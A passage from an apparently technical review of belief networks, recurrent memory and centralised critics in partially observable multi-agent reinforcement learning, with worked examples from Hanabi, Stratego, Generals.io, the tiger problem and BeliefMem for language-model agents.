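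Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, replaced the exact belief with a network that predicts the player's own hand from its oldest card to its newest. They made two other changes to save time:

- The search plays only a fixed number of steps ahead, then uses the policy's own estimate of the remaining score.
- The policy's recurrent memory reads only public information, and the private cards enter separately. One memory vector therefore serves every sampled hand, and the search doesn't have to replay the game from the beginning for each one.

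With a search 16 steps deep, the results for policies trained for 20 hours in the standard game were as follows, along with two variants that have larger hands:

| Cards per hand | Policy alone | Exact search | Learned Belief Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.08 | 24.52 (215 s per game) | 24.48 (47 s) |
| 6 | 24.57 | 24.82 (1,747 s) | 24.76 (42 s) |
| 7, with fewer hints | 23.67 | ran out of memory | 24.26 (58 s) |

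Across policies of three strengths in the standard game, the 16-step search kept 91 per cent of exact search's improvement and ran 4.6 times faster. A one-step search kept 55 per cent and ran 35.8 times faster. The advantage grows with the amount of hidden information, because a sixth card makes the exact belief much longer but adds only one more prediction for the network.

When total training time is fixed, more time for the policy leaves less for the belief network. With 24 hours in total, Hu and colleagues got the best results from about 18 hours on the policy and 6 on the belief network. Training the policy for longer made it stronger by itself, but search using that policy performed worse.

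The network's beliefs hold only for the policy that generated its training games. When both players searched, the average score fell from 24.48 to 24.34, because each player no longer followed the policy that the other's belief network had learned. Playing out every sampled game to the end also did slightly worse than stopping after 16 steps. Hu and colleagues suspect that the full-length searches led to situations that were rare in training. The belief network failed completely in 0.1 per cent of games with full-length searches, compared with 0.0083 per cent with the shorter ones. Hu and colleagues propose retraining it on games played with search. Retraining on games from the improved policies would be worth trying in HoneyComb too.

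### Ataraxos

Ataraxos, the program that Sokota and colleagues built for Stratego, applies the same idea to far more hidden information. Players arrange their pieces in secret and then take turns moving, and a battle reveals both pieces. One network chooses the setup and another chooses the moves. Both learn through self-play, with large policy changes early on and smaller ones later.

After that training, a belief network learns from new self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. It is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Its first half takes as input the squares that pieces can occupy and features such as which pieces have threatened others or fled from them. Its second half predicts the hidden pieces one by one, row by row. The belief network has 57 million weights, about four times as many as the move network, but took about an eighth of the total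 computing time. The whole system cost less than $8,000 to train.

At each turn, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It samples possible sets of opposing pieces from the belief network. The number of samples is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves.
2. It tries every legal move against each sampled set and continues the game to a depth of 40 moves, with the move network playing both sides.
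3. It uses the move network's estimate of the outcome, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, at the final positions. The average for move m is its value q(m).
4. It updates its policy once and draws its move from the result.

The update in step 4 is

π_search(m) ∝ [exp(q(m)) × ρ(m)^α × π(m)^β]^(1/(α+β))

where π is the move network's policy and ρ is a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random move for it. Ataraxos uses α = 0.002 and β = 0.02. Suppose two moves have equal probabilities under both π and ρ. If one has a value 0.02 higher, the update plays it 71 per cent of the time, and with a lead of 0.1 this rises to 99 per cent. A move that the network plays 1 per cent of the time needs a lead of about 0.09 to draw level with one that it plays 99 per cent of the time. The search can therefore overrule the network, but only for a clear gain.

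Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Stratego titles than anyone else. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

These results don't show how much the belief network contributed. Sokota and colleagues measured this separately, using Elo ratings, on which a lead of 100 points corresponds to scoring about 64 per cent:

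| Version | Elo | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 | 2091 to 2100 |
| Search with the belief implied by random play | 2148 | 2108 to 2188 |
| Search with the learned belief | 2218 | 2177 to 2266 |
| Search with the learned belief, but β = 0 | 1733 | 1701 to 1761 |

The belief in the second row assumes that the opponent arranged and moved its pieces at random. It still uses the rules, so a piece that has moved can't be a bomb or the flag. Search with this crude belief added 53 Elo points, and replacing it with the learned belief added another 70. If the two ratings were estimated independently, the 70-point gain is uncertain by about 60 points either way. The learned belief probably helps, but its contribution could be small. Sokota and colleagues also warn that Elo is a flawed measure in Stratego.

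Setting β to zero, which removes the pull towards the trained policy, weakened play far more than using the crude belief did. The search then played much worse than the move network alone, because it had found moves that exploited the move network's quirks but failed against other opponents.

Most of the playing strength seems to come from self-play. In Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces a side, the policy without search or a belief network beat three of the four top-ranked players. Against Niemeijer, the policy alone won 26 games, lost 21 and drew 3, and with search it won 31, lost 14 and drew 5. Ataraxos also beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. The policy alone was already ahead of those programs, and search increased its lead.

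Sokota and colleagues report record scores in Hanabi for two, three, four and five players. The two-player record is debatable, because Ataraxos averaged 24.654 and Hu and colleagues had already reported 24.66 for exact search with their largest policy. Search helped most with five players, raising the average score from 23.485 to 24.410 and the share of perfect games from 27 to 58 per cent.

Ataraxos's scores rose with each additional player that searched, whereas Learned Belief Search got worse when a second player searched. The design of the belief network can't explain this, since Ataraxos copied it from Hu and colleagues for Hanabi. The difference more likely comes from how each program uses its search results. Learned Belief Search switches entirely to the action that looks best, while Ataraxos shifts probability towards it in a single update, which may keep the players closer to the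 policy that the belief network learned. This explanation is a guess, because the programs also trained their policies differently.

Ataraxos has no learned memory in Stratego. Its networks receive the last 32 moves and a set of hand-designed features that summarise earlier events. Sokota and colleagues found that the belief network performed much better at equal compute when it could learn from the sequence of positions, using either attention over time or a recurrent network. The same change did not improve policy training at equal compute, because the larger networks ran more slowly and needed more computer memory. They think it might help with more compute.

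### Recognising a bad belief network

A belief network always produces an answer, so its mistakes are easy to overlook. One basic check is calibration. Of the cards in new games that the network gives a 70 per cent chance of being playable, about 70 per cent should be playable. A calibrated network can still be uninformative. For example, a network that always answers 0.5 in the tiger problem is perfectly calibrated.

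The log-likelihood on new games reveals this if there is something to compare it with. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues compared their network with the exact belief and with a rules-only belief, which uses only the hints and card counts. The network was considerably better than the rules-only belief but not as good as the exact one, especially late in the game. A network that can't beat the rules-only belief has learned nothing from how the players behave. When the exact belief is impossible to compute, researchers can compute it for a smaller version of the problem and use that as the upper reference.

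The test games must come from the policies that the agents will meet. The HoneyComb network could have passed both checks on games with random movement. Muglich and colleagues tested how well belief networks generalise to new policies, using Hanabi policies that had developed different conventions. They trained the networks on one, six or twelve policies and tested them on policies left out of training. Networks trained on several policies predicted the cards almost as well as a network trained on the test policy.

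They then trained a policy to play with six partners and tested it with unfamiliar ones. It averaged 10.29 points, or 12.36 when it also received the belief network's memory vector. Adding a search lowered the score to 12.03 with beliefs trained on a single policy and raised it to 12.47 with a belief trained on six, but both changes are small compared with the standard errors of about one point. All these scores are far below the 23.97 that the original policies averaged with copies of themselves, so predicting an unfamiliar partner's cards well is not enough to play well with that partner.

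Ataraxos has a similar weakness because its belief network was trained only on self-play, so it makes predictions as if every opponent played like Ataraxos. To make it more robust against people, Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the network during training, a standard technique called dropout. They don't report how accurate its predictions were in the games against Niemeijer.

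Another warning sign is a prediction that describes no possible state. Belief-I2Q averages its samples before passing them to the policy. In Oracle, before an agent visited the corner that reveals the treasure, the average put the treasure near the midpoint of the three possible corners, where it can never be. The belief also includes a measure of spread, which indicates that the location is uncertain but not that there are exactly three candidates. After the visit, the average moved to the correct corner.

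A designer can test for this by checking each prediction against the rules. During play, Learned Belief Search rejects any sampled hand that contradicts what the player can see, and returns to the original policy if too few remain. A rising rejection rate shows that the game has moved away from the training data. Individual samples can pass this test even when their average would fail it, so a policy that needs the separate possibilities should receive several samples without averaging them, as Moreno and colleagues' agents did in the growl game.

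## Giving the policy a memory

A belief network is a second model that the designer has to train, check and retrain whenever the policies change. For many agents, designers instead give the policy a memory and train the two together on reward, without specifying what the memory should contain.

### Folding each observation into a vector

A recurrent network carries a memory vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, from one time step to the next. At each step it combines the old vector m with a new input x, usually the latest observation and the agent's own last action, to produce a new vector m′. Further layers turn m′ into a probability for each action. A belief update also combines an old summary with new information, but it follows Bayes' rule, whereas the recurrent update is learned in training.

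The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a common design:

z = σ(W_z x + U_z m + b_z)

r = σ(W_r x + U_r m + b_r)

c = tanh(W x + U(r ⊙ m) + b)

m′ = (1 − z) ⊙ m + z ⊙ c

Training sets the matrices W and U and the vectors b. The function σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The vector c is a candidate for the new memory. The update gate z sets how much of each number in the old memory the candidate replaces, and the reset gate r sets how much the candidate depends on the old memory.

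In the single-agent tiger problem, one number could be enough memory. It would rise slightly after each "left" and fall slightly after each "right", so it would approximate the count that determines the belief. After the agent opens a door, a z near 1 and a c near 0 would reset the number to about 0.

With 64 inputs and 64 numbers in memory, each of the six matrices has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. One step takes 24,576 multiplications for the matrices and 192 for the gates, about 25,000 in total. This total is the same whether the environment has two states or 10²⁶, and it doesn't grow as the episode goes on. An exact belief over one robot's 400 possible cells can take 400² = 160,000 multiplications per step if every cell can lead to every other.

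A recurrent policy learns from experience, so it doesn't need T, O or the partners' policies. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) trained single agents for 10 million steps to remember one bit, and for 60 million steps to control simulated robots. Without a model, the designer loses any explicit measure of uncertainty, because the memory vector doesn't give probabilities and a search can't sample possible states from it. Training also doesn't guarantee that the vector keeps the information the policy needs.

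With several agents, memory can also help an agent infer how the others act. Zhou, Asher and colleagues studied this in *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using repeated rock-paper-scissors against opponents whose habits changed from one episode to the next. A policy without memory averages zero reward against them. Zhou and colleagues wrote a small recurrent rule by hand, m′ = γm + x, where x marks the opponent's latest move. With γ = 1, the memory counts how often the opponent has played each move, and the agent plays whatever beats the most frequent one. A GRU trained only on reward matched this rule within hundreds of episodes.

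The hand-written rule is not quite optimal, although Zhou and colleagues call it that. Suppose all mixtures of habits were equally likely at first, and the opponent has since played rock three times, scissors twice and paper never. The rule chooses paper, which earns 0.125 per round on average, but rock would earn 0.25. The memory contains all the information the agent needs, so the mistake is in how the rule uses it.

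### Six kinds of memory

The designer can choose among several kinds of memory. The table counts the multiplications in one layer with 64 inputs and 64 units.

| Memory | Multiplications per step | Reach into the past | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last four observations | 16,000 | exactly four steps | anything older is lost |
| Hand-built features | a few per feature | unlimited, for the chosen facts | the designer must know what matters |
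| GRU | 25,000 | no fixed limit, but old inputs fade | training signals vanish or explode |
| Transformer with 1,000 stored steps | 140,000 | every stored step | computation grows with the number of steps |
| Linear recurrent unit | 8,400 | depends on the decay rates | the update can't react to events |
| Retention | 25,000 | depends on the decay rate | older information fades at a set rate |

A window of recent observations is the easiest kind of memory to train, because the network takes it as one large input. A short window can be enough when new observations correct old errors, but it fails when an agent has to remember or count something for longer than the window covers. *Information State Embedding in Partially Observable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two agents that have to meet in a maze where every position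 looks the same. One agent has to move right seven times and then turn. If it remembers only its last four moves, it can't tell the fifth position from the eighth, so it either turns too early or gets stuck at the end.

Mao and colleagues also compared a four-step window with a recurrent network on standard team problems. The agents in each team shared one set of network weights, and the planner in the last column had the full model:

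| Problem | Recurrent memory | Four-step window | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 4 steps | 2.97 | 3.78 | 4.80 |
| Dec-Tiger, 7 steps | 0.85 | 1.89 | 9.99 |
| Box pushing, 7 steps | 106.76 | 143.53 | 156.42 |
| Meeting on a grid, 10 steps | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.68 |

The recurrent network did better only on the grid. In the four-step tiger problem, both kinds of memory could hold the whole history, so the recurrent network probably did worse because it was harder to train. Both were far behind the planner at seven steps, perhaps partly because Mao and colleagues trained the networks only on ten-step episodes.

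A policy can also combine windows and recurrence. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a general memory model that computes each new memory vector from an earlier one and everything since. When only one step separates the two vectors, the model is an ordinary recurrent network.

Training a recurrent network requires tracing the effect of each early input through every later step. If each step multiplies this training signal by 0.9, only 0.5 per cent of it is left after 50 steps, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow more than a hundredfold. Gates reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026) uses a matrix that rotates the memory vector without changing its length. In some single-agent tasks, its agents earned two to three times the reward of the baselines.

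A transformer stores past steps separately. At each new step, it compares the current input with all of them and takes a weighted average. It can therefore recall an old event directly, but the computation for a whole episode grows with the square of the episode's length. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason transformers have had less impact in reinforcement learning than in other fields. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues also cite evidence that transformers remember well but don't help the agent work out which earlier action led to a reward.

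In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), single agents with recurrent or transformer memories did better than agents that used only the current observation. The agents with memories still did worse than agents that received more of the environment state, so neither kind of memory recovered all the missing information.

A linear recurrent unit drops the gates and uses m′ = Λm + Bx, where Λ multiplies each number in memory by its own fixed factor. A factor of 0.99 leaves 0.6 per cent of an input after 512 steps, and a factor of 0.999 leaves 60 per cent. Because the update is linear, training can process many time steps in parallel. But a fixed factor can't wipe the memory in response to an event, such as a door opening in the tiger problem. Later layers have to make up for this unless the designer lets the factors depend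 on the input.

Wang and colleagues tested how long agents could remember by showing them one bit, followed by blank observations, and then asking for the bit. GRU agents always answered correctly after delays of up to 128 steps, and agents with linear recurrent units did so after delays of up to 512.

Retention is similar, but its memory is a matrix. From each input, the network computes three vectors, k, v and q. It updates the memory S to S′ = γS + kᵀv, then reads it by computing qS′. *Sable* (Mahjoub et al., 2024) adapted retention for teams. According to *Oryx* (2025), which builds on *Sable*, the computation per step grows linearly with the number of agents and stays constant over time. To keep long episodes manageable in training, *Sable* splits episodes into fixed-length chunks and passes the memory from each chunk to the next.

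*Sable* reports significantly better results than existing methods across six multi-agent environments. This doesn't show how much retention contributed, because Sable also differs from its competitors in other ways. It processes all the agents' observations together, so it suits teams that can pool what they see while acting. The comparisons by Wang and colleagues and by Bhethanabhotla and colleagues isolate memory's effect better, but they involve only one agent. For a decentralised team, a ranking of memory types from either kind of study is therefore a starting point for tests. Some multi-agent benchmarks can't be used for these tests, because memory doesn't improve results on them.

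### Whether the memory vector becomes a belief

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks on single-agent tasks for which they could compute or approximate the true belief. They estimated the mutual information between the memory vector and the belief, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities.

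In one task, a signal at the start of a corridor tells the agent whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end. With a corridor of length 50, there are 51 positions and two locations for the treasure, so the true belief contains log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best networks' memory vectors held about 6.5 bits of information about the belief, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The correlation between information and reward was 0.82 in this task and between 0.53 and 0.60 in four others. Networks using LSTM, an older gated design, struggled at length 50, and GRUs began to struggle at length 100. In both cases, the memory vectors contained less information about the belief.

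The total number of bits can be misleading. Of the 6.67 bits, 5.67 concern the agent's position and only one concerns the treasure. A network that tracked its position perfectly but forgot the signal would exceed the 5-bit threshold and still turn the wrong way half the time. A high score also doesn't show that the network computes a belief. The belief follows from the history, so a memory that recorded the whole history would contain all the information in the belief.

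Another experiment by Lambrechts and colleagues gives better evidence that the networks do more than record what they observe. The researchers added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, along with noisy readings of them. During training, the memory vectors lost information about these variables and gained information about the ones that mattered. This continued long after the policy had become optimal.

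Training on reward does not require the network to keep a full belief, because it changes the memory only in ways that improve the policy or its predictions of reward. In the single-agent tiger problem, the best rule is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. Before each new sound, the agent therefore needs to know only whether the left is ahead by one, behind by one or level, since a more detailed belief would not change its actions.

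Training on reward can also fail to produce the parts of a belief that the agent does need. If the reward comes long after the relevant observation, the training signal may be too weak when it reaches that observation. If the agent never gets far enough to use the information, there is no signal at all. Lambrechts and colleagues avoided this in the corridor by directing half of the agent's exploratory moves towards the far end. The auxiliary losses described earlier are another remedy.

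In a team, training on reward encourages a memory to distinguish histories that a network trained to predict only the environment state could treat as the same. In the two-agent tiger problem, two histories gave the same belief about the tiger, but listening was worth 3.7 after one and −24 after the other. The measurements by Lambrechts and colleagues can't show whether a memory trained on reward learns this distinction, since their tasks involve no other agents.

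A memory vector may not need to resemble a belief. Wang and colleagues froze the recurrent units at random weights and trained only the other layers, including those that read the memory. On 18 memory tasks, frozen linear recurrent units scored 0.464 on average and trained ones scored 0.458. Frozen GRUs scored 89 per cent as high as trained ones. In robot control, freezing the recurrent units lowered the reward by 5 per cent for linear units and 8 per cent for GRUs.

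A frozen memory can't have learned to compute a belief. It keeps a scrambled, fading record of what the agent has seen, and the layers after it learn to extract the information the policy uses. When Wang and colleagues also froze the layers between recurrent units, the linear version's score fell from 0.464 to 0.392. They cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen memories failed at counting tasks, so frozen memories may not work as well when the best action depends on small differences in a count. Still, a frozen memory is a useful baseline for measuring how much it helps to train the recurrent unit.

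### How much a compressed memory can lose

An information state is a summary that the agent can update step by step and that predicts both the reward and the agent's future summaries. The belief is one example. In the tiger problem, the difference between the numbers of "lefts" and "rights" is another, as long as the agent only listens. For teams, Mao and colleagues also require each agent's summary to be as good as the agent's full history for predicting what the other agents privately know.

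An approximate information state allows small errors. In the version by Mao and colleagues, ε limits the error in the expected reward for one step, and δ limits the error in the distribution of the next belief. They measure the second error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If L limits how quickly the value can change with the belief, the total error in the value at step t of a T-step problem is at most

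(T − t + 1)(ε + Lδ)

With ten steps left, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and L = 10, the value computed from the compressed memory differs from the true value by at most 2 points. This bound grows only linearly with the number of remaining steps, although the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

L can be large when a small change in belief matters a lot. If an agent in the tiger problem opens the right-hand door while its partner listens, each 0.01 increase in the probability that the tiger is on the left adds 1.1 points to the expected reward. A memory would have to be very accurate in that case for the bound to be useful.

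The theorem assumes that the compression never gives two different summaries of private information the same vector. This rules out a four-step window, which gives the same vector for the maze agent's fifth and eighth positions. Mao and colleagues don't calculate ε and δ for their recurrent network, because that would require knowing how well the network can represent histories. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee anything about a particular trained network. Its main practical use is to suggest measuring how well the memory predicts the next reward and the next belief.

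Another approach is to fix the amount of memory in advance and look for the best policy that fits. Sinha and colleagues give each agent a small number of memory states. At each step, a rule sets the agent's action and next memory state based on its current observation and memory state. In the tiger problem, with three memory states and two sounds, the rule covers six cases, each with nine possible choices (three actions times three next memory states). The number of cases and the number of choices stay the same however long the history gets.

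The environment state, the observations and all the agents' memory states together form a Markov process. With the other policies fixed, a planner can therefore find one agent's best response by working backwards from the last step. Replacing that agent's policy with the best response never lowers the team's expected return. Unlike training a recurrent network, this method needs a full model of the environment.

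Changing one policy at a time can still leave the team with a poor joint policy. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, two agents each choose a or b. The team earns 2 if both choose a, 6 if both choose b, and −10 if they differ. If each starts by choosing a 90 per cent of the time, the first agent averages 0.8 by choosing a and −8.4 by choosing b. The first agent therefore settles on a, its partner does the same, and the team earns 2 instead of the possible 6.

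To avoid this, Sinha and colleagues first score each action by (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)], where X is the reward, which gives more weight to high rewards. With λ = 1, a scores 1.9 and b scores 3.7, so the first agent chooses b, its partner follows, and the team earns 6. The planner then gradually lowers λ towards zero, so the final policy maximises the ordinary average reward.

### Generals.io without a belief model

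Hand-built memory was enough for top-level play in Generals.io, an online strategy game. Two players expand their territory on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Each player sees only its own cells and those next to them. A public scoreboard shows each player's total land and army units.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent with no belief network and no search. Its network is a transformer with 15 million weights, but it attends to parts of the board, not to past time steps. Like Ataraxos in Stratego, it carries no learned memory from one step to the next. Instead, the program updates a set of maps by fixed rules and passes them to the network. They record:

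- which cells the player has ever seen, and where it has seen enemy units;
- the positions of all the generals, castles and mountains it has discovered;
- the last enemy army it saw on each cell, and how long ago that was;
- how the visible armies on each cell changed over the last seven steps.

The network also receives the opponent's land and army totals for the last 512 steps, which can reveal what is happening out of sight. For example, taking a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 units, so a sudden drop of that size with no battle in view suggests that the opponent has captured one. Self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average, so the window often misses the opening, but the maps keep what the player discovered then.

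Straka and colleagues trained the agent by self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. They placed the generals close together in early games and further apart as the agent improved, because an untrained agent would almost never find a distant one. Each update used only the quarter of the recorded moves whose results differed most from the network's predictions. In the final games, the agent used a running average of the network's weights over training, which played better than the latest weights.

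The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial on the public ladder. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5 per cent. It beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It ran on a laptop and made a move every half second.

It also won all 13 rated games against Human.exe, a rule-based program that does keep an explicit belief. Human.exe tracks armies along several possible routes after they disappear from view, and uses the scoreboard to infer where the enemy general is. The result doesn't show that features are better than beliefs, because the two programs also choose their moves in completely different ways. Straka and colleagues didn't test the agent without its memory features, so it's unknown how much those features contributed.

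Part of the network does behave somewhat like a belief. Straka and colleagues examined the 56 attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the board the network draws on. The table shows how often the strongest attention of one head fell on or near the enemy general, with the board divided into 64 patches:

| Stage of the game | On the correct patch | Within one patch |
|---|---|---|
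| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After meeting the enemy, general unseen | 32% | 79% |
| General found | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess | 1.6% | 12% |

The middle row is the most interesting because the network can't see the general at that stage and has to infer its position. In one game, the attention narrowed further while the player saw no enemy, perhaps because an opponent that started nearby would already have attacked. But this attention head was the best of the 56, and Straka and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses it to choose moves. Even if it does, the general's location is only a small part of a belief about the whole board.

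### Explicit probabilities for language-model agents

Agents built on language models often store what they learn as text outside the model. An agent that sees several requests to an online service fail might write "service X is down", avoid the service, and never discover that the fault was temporary. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by storing several possible conclusions, each with a number for how well the evidence supports it.

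The system, BeliefMem, works as follows:

1. The language model reads a new observation and extracts possible conclusions, each with a strength between 0 and 1.
2. If the subject is new, BeliefMem stores each conclusion with a starting value between 0.7 and 0.9.
3. If the observation supports a stored conclusion with value p, the new value is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99, where Δ is the strength of the new evidence.
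4. If the observation supports a competing conclusion, the value of the old one drops to 0.25.
5. When the agent needs information, BeliefMem retrieves the most relevant and recent entries, with up to four conclusions for each subject.

Suppose "service X is down" starts with a value of 0.7 and two more failures follow, each with strength 0.7. The value rises to 0.91 and then to 0.973. If a request then succeeds, the value falls to 0.25, and "service X is working" enters the memory with a value of at least 0.7.

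Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo, which asks questions about long conversations, and on ALFWorld, in which an agent carries out household tasks described in text. On LoCoMo, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model, BeliefMem scored 42.4 for word overlap with the correct answers. The best competitor, Mem0, scored 35.2 in the same tests and 41.0 in its developers' own report. With GPT-4o, BeliefMem scored 42.9 and the best competitor scored 39.7. On ALFWorld, BeliefMem completed 58.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 54.0 per cent for the best competitor and 22.4 per cent for an agent without memory. With only half of the stored experience, BeliefMem completed 59.9 per cent.

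When BeliefMem stored one conclusion for each subject instead of several, its results fell to 22.6 on LoCoMo and 28.7 per cent on ALFWorld. The drop probably overstates the benefit of keeping alternatives. Mem0 also stores single conclusions but did much better than this reduced version on both tests, so the reduced version must have had other weaknesses. In a more direct test, with false conclusions planted in the memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of them as a memory with single conclusions.

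Liao and colleagues describe the stored values as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities. The values also don't have to add up to one, so they aren't a belief in the strict sense. The update treats every failure as independent evidence, although one temporary fault could cause a dozen failures in a row. A contradiction always lowers the old value to 0.25, whether one observation supported it or a hundred. Under Bayes' rule, the drop would depend on the strength of the evidence on both sides.

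## Using hidden information during training only

During centralised training, a simulator can provide the true state of the environment while the agents learn. A designer can train belief networks to predict these states, and can also use the states to score the agents' actions.

### A critic that sees the whole state

Many methods train two kinds of network. The actor is an agent's policy. The critic predicts how much reward the team will collect from now on. Only the actor chooses actions, so the critic can receive inputs that no agent will ever see. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested a method of this kind called MAPPO. It repeats four steps:

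1. The agents play in the simulator with their current policies, while the program records the environment state along with each agent's observations and actions.
2. The critic learns to predict the team's future reward V(s) from the state s.
3. The program scores each action by its advantage, r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. A positive advantage means that things went better than the critic expected. (MAPPO combines these scores over several steps.)
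4. Each actor makes actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A limit on each update keeps the policy from changing too much at once.

After training, the designer deletes the critic. Each agent keeps its policy network and, if the network is recurrent, its own memory vector.

Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with IPPO, the same algorithm with a critic that sees only what the agent sees. In StarCraft battles where each agent controls one unit, their win rates were within four percentage points on 22 of 23 maps. The exception was a battle of 27 marines against 30, which MAPPO won 93.8 per cent of the time and IPPO 69.5 per cent. In two-player Hanabi, MAPPO averaged 23.89 points and IPPO 24.00, but with five players MAPPO averaged 23.04 and IPPO 20.75. Giving the critic extra information can clearly help, but it made little difference on most of these tasks.

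### Splitting one team value

QMIX, from Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, has no separate actor. It learns a value for every action and picks the action with the highest one. A single table of joint actions would be too large, since ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. QMIX instead builds the team's value from the agents' separate values:

1. Each agent has a recurrent network that turns its own history into a value Qᵢ for each of its actions.
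2. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into one team value, Q_tot. Its weights are never negative, so raising one agent's value can't lower the team's.
3. Further networks, called hypernetworks, read the environment state and produce the weights of the mixing network. The state can therefore change how much each agent's value counts.
4. Training reduces the squared difference between Q_tot and r + γ max Q_tot′, where the maximum is over joint actions at the next step.

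Because of the rule about weights, the best joint action consists of each agent's own best action. Finding it for ten agents requires comparing 50 values instead of 9.8 million. After training, the designer deletes the mixing network and the hypernetworks, and each agent uses its own network to pick its highest-valued action.

An earlier method, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds the agents' values and doesn't use the state. QMIX can represent more than a sum, but not a case in which an agent's best action depends on what its partner does at the same step, as in the tiger problem. With the tiger on the left, an agent should open the right door if its partner listens or opens the right door. If its partner opens the left door, the agent should also open the left door, because the reward is then −50, compared with −100 for opening the right door and −101 for listening. No mixing network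 with non-negative weights can reproduce all of the problem's rewards.

### Why a critic that knows the door undervalues listening

Both methods can go wrong if the critic's input includes the state but the agents' inputs don't. In the tiger problem, listening changes the agents' beliefs but leaves the tiger where it is, so the next state s′ is the same as s. If the critic's only input is the state and there is no discounting, V(s′) and V(s) cancel, and the advantage of listening is just its reward, −2, whatever the agents hear. The critic credits the whole gain to opening the door, even though listening made that safe.

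In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) work through an example in which opening a door ends the episode. Both agents listen twice, and each then opens the door opposite the side it has heard more often, or a random door if it has heard each side once. Opening the doors this way gives an average reward of −12.175, and the two listens bring the total to −16.175.

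A critic that takes only the state as input assigns a joint listen a value of −18.175. The state doesn't record whether the agents have listened before, and two of the three joint actions in every episode are listens, so this value assumes a two-in-three chance that each listen is followed by another. Under that assumption, the agents would listen three times on average instead of twice.

The critic gives the same score after every history, so its error can be much larger than two points. If both agents have heard "left" twice, listening once more and then opening the right door is worth about 17.9. (Lyu and colleagues give 19.93, which leaves out the penalty for the extra listen.) If one agent has heard "left" twice and the other "right" twice, listening once more is worth −102, because they will then open different doors. As Amato points out, a state-based critic has only two values here,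 one for each position of the tiger, no matter how long the histories are.

Lyu and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Two joint histories can give the same belief about the state but lead the agents to act differently afterwards. The true values of these histories usually differ, but averaging a state-based critic's scores over the belief gives the same number for both. Policy updates can therefore be biased, meaning they are wrong on average and more data won't correct them.

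Methods that choose the highest-valued action face a related risk. Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability*, consider the last step of a two-step tiger game. The tiger is on the right, but one agent has heard it on the left and the other on the right. A value function based on the state assigns 20 to both agents opening the left door. Given only what the agents heard, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so opening the left door together has an expected value of −15, which is worse than the −2 for listening.

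### When the bias vanishes, and how to remove it

A state-based critic is unbiased if averaging its scores over the belief gives the correct value for every history:

Q(h, a) = Σₛ Pr(s | h) Q(s, a)

Here h is the joint history and a the joint action. This holds, at least approximately, when remembering the past adds little to what the agents can see now. In the original StarCraft benchmark, each unit sees everything within a certain range without error, and distant units rarely affect its best action. Lyu and colleagues found that state-based critics performed best on most of the StarCraft maps they tested. They conclude that popular benchmarks have hidden the problem because these benchmarks rarely require agents to gather information.

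Giving the critic both the joint history and the state removes the bias, because its scores Q(h, s, a), averaged over the belief, always equal the correct value Q(h, a). The state still helps by making the rewards easier to predict.

The drawback is noisier updates. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a barista who doesn't know whether a customer wants coffee or tea. The right drink earns 1 and the wrong one −1. A critic given only the barista's history values tea at 0 every time, while one also given the customer's preference values it at 1 or −1. The average is the same, but with the second critic the barista needs to serve more customers to learn it.

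In their experiments, the history-and-state critic did about as well as the others on most tasks and clearly better in a predator–prey game. They recommend it as the default for an unfamiliar task. The state-based critic's bias can occasionally help. In a task where two agents push a box to a near target for 10 points or a far one for 100, the agents with a state-based critic reached the far target, while those with history-based critics went to the near one.

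### AERIAL and MessySMAC

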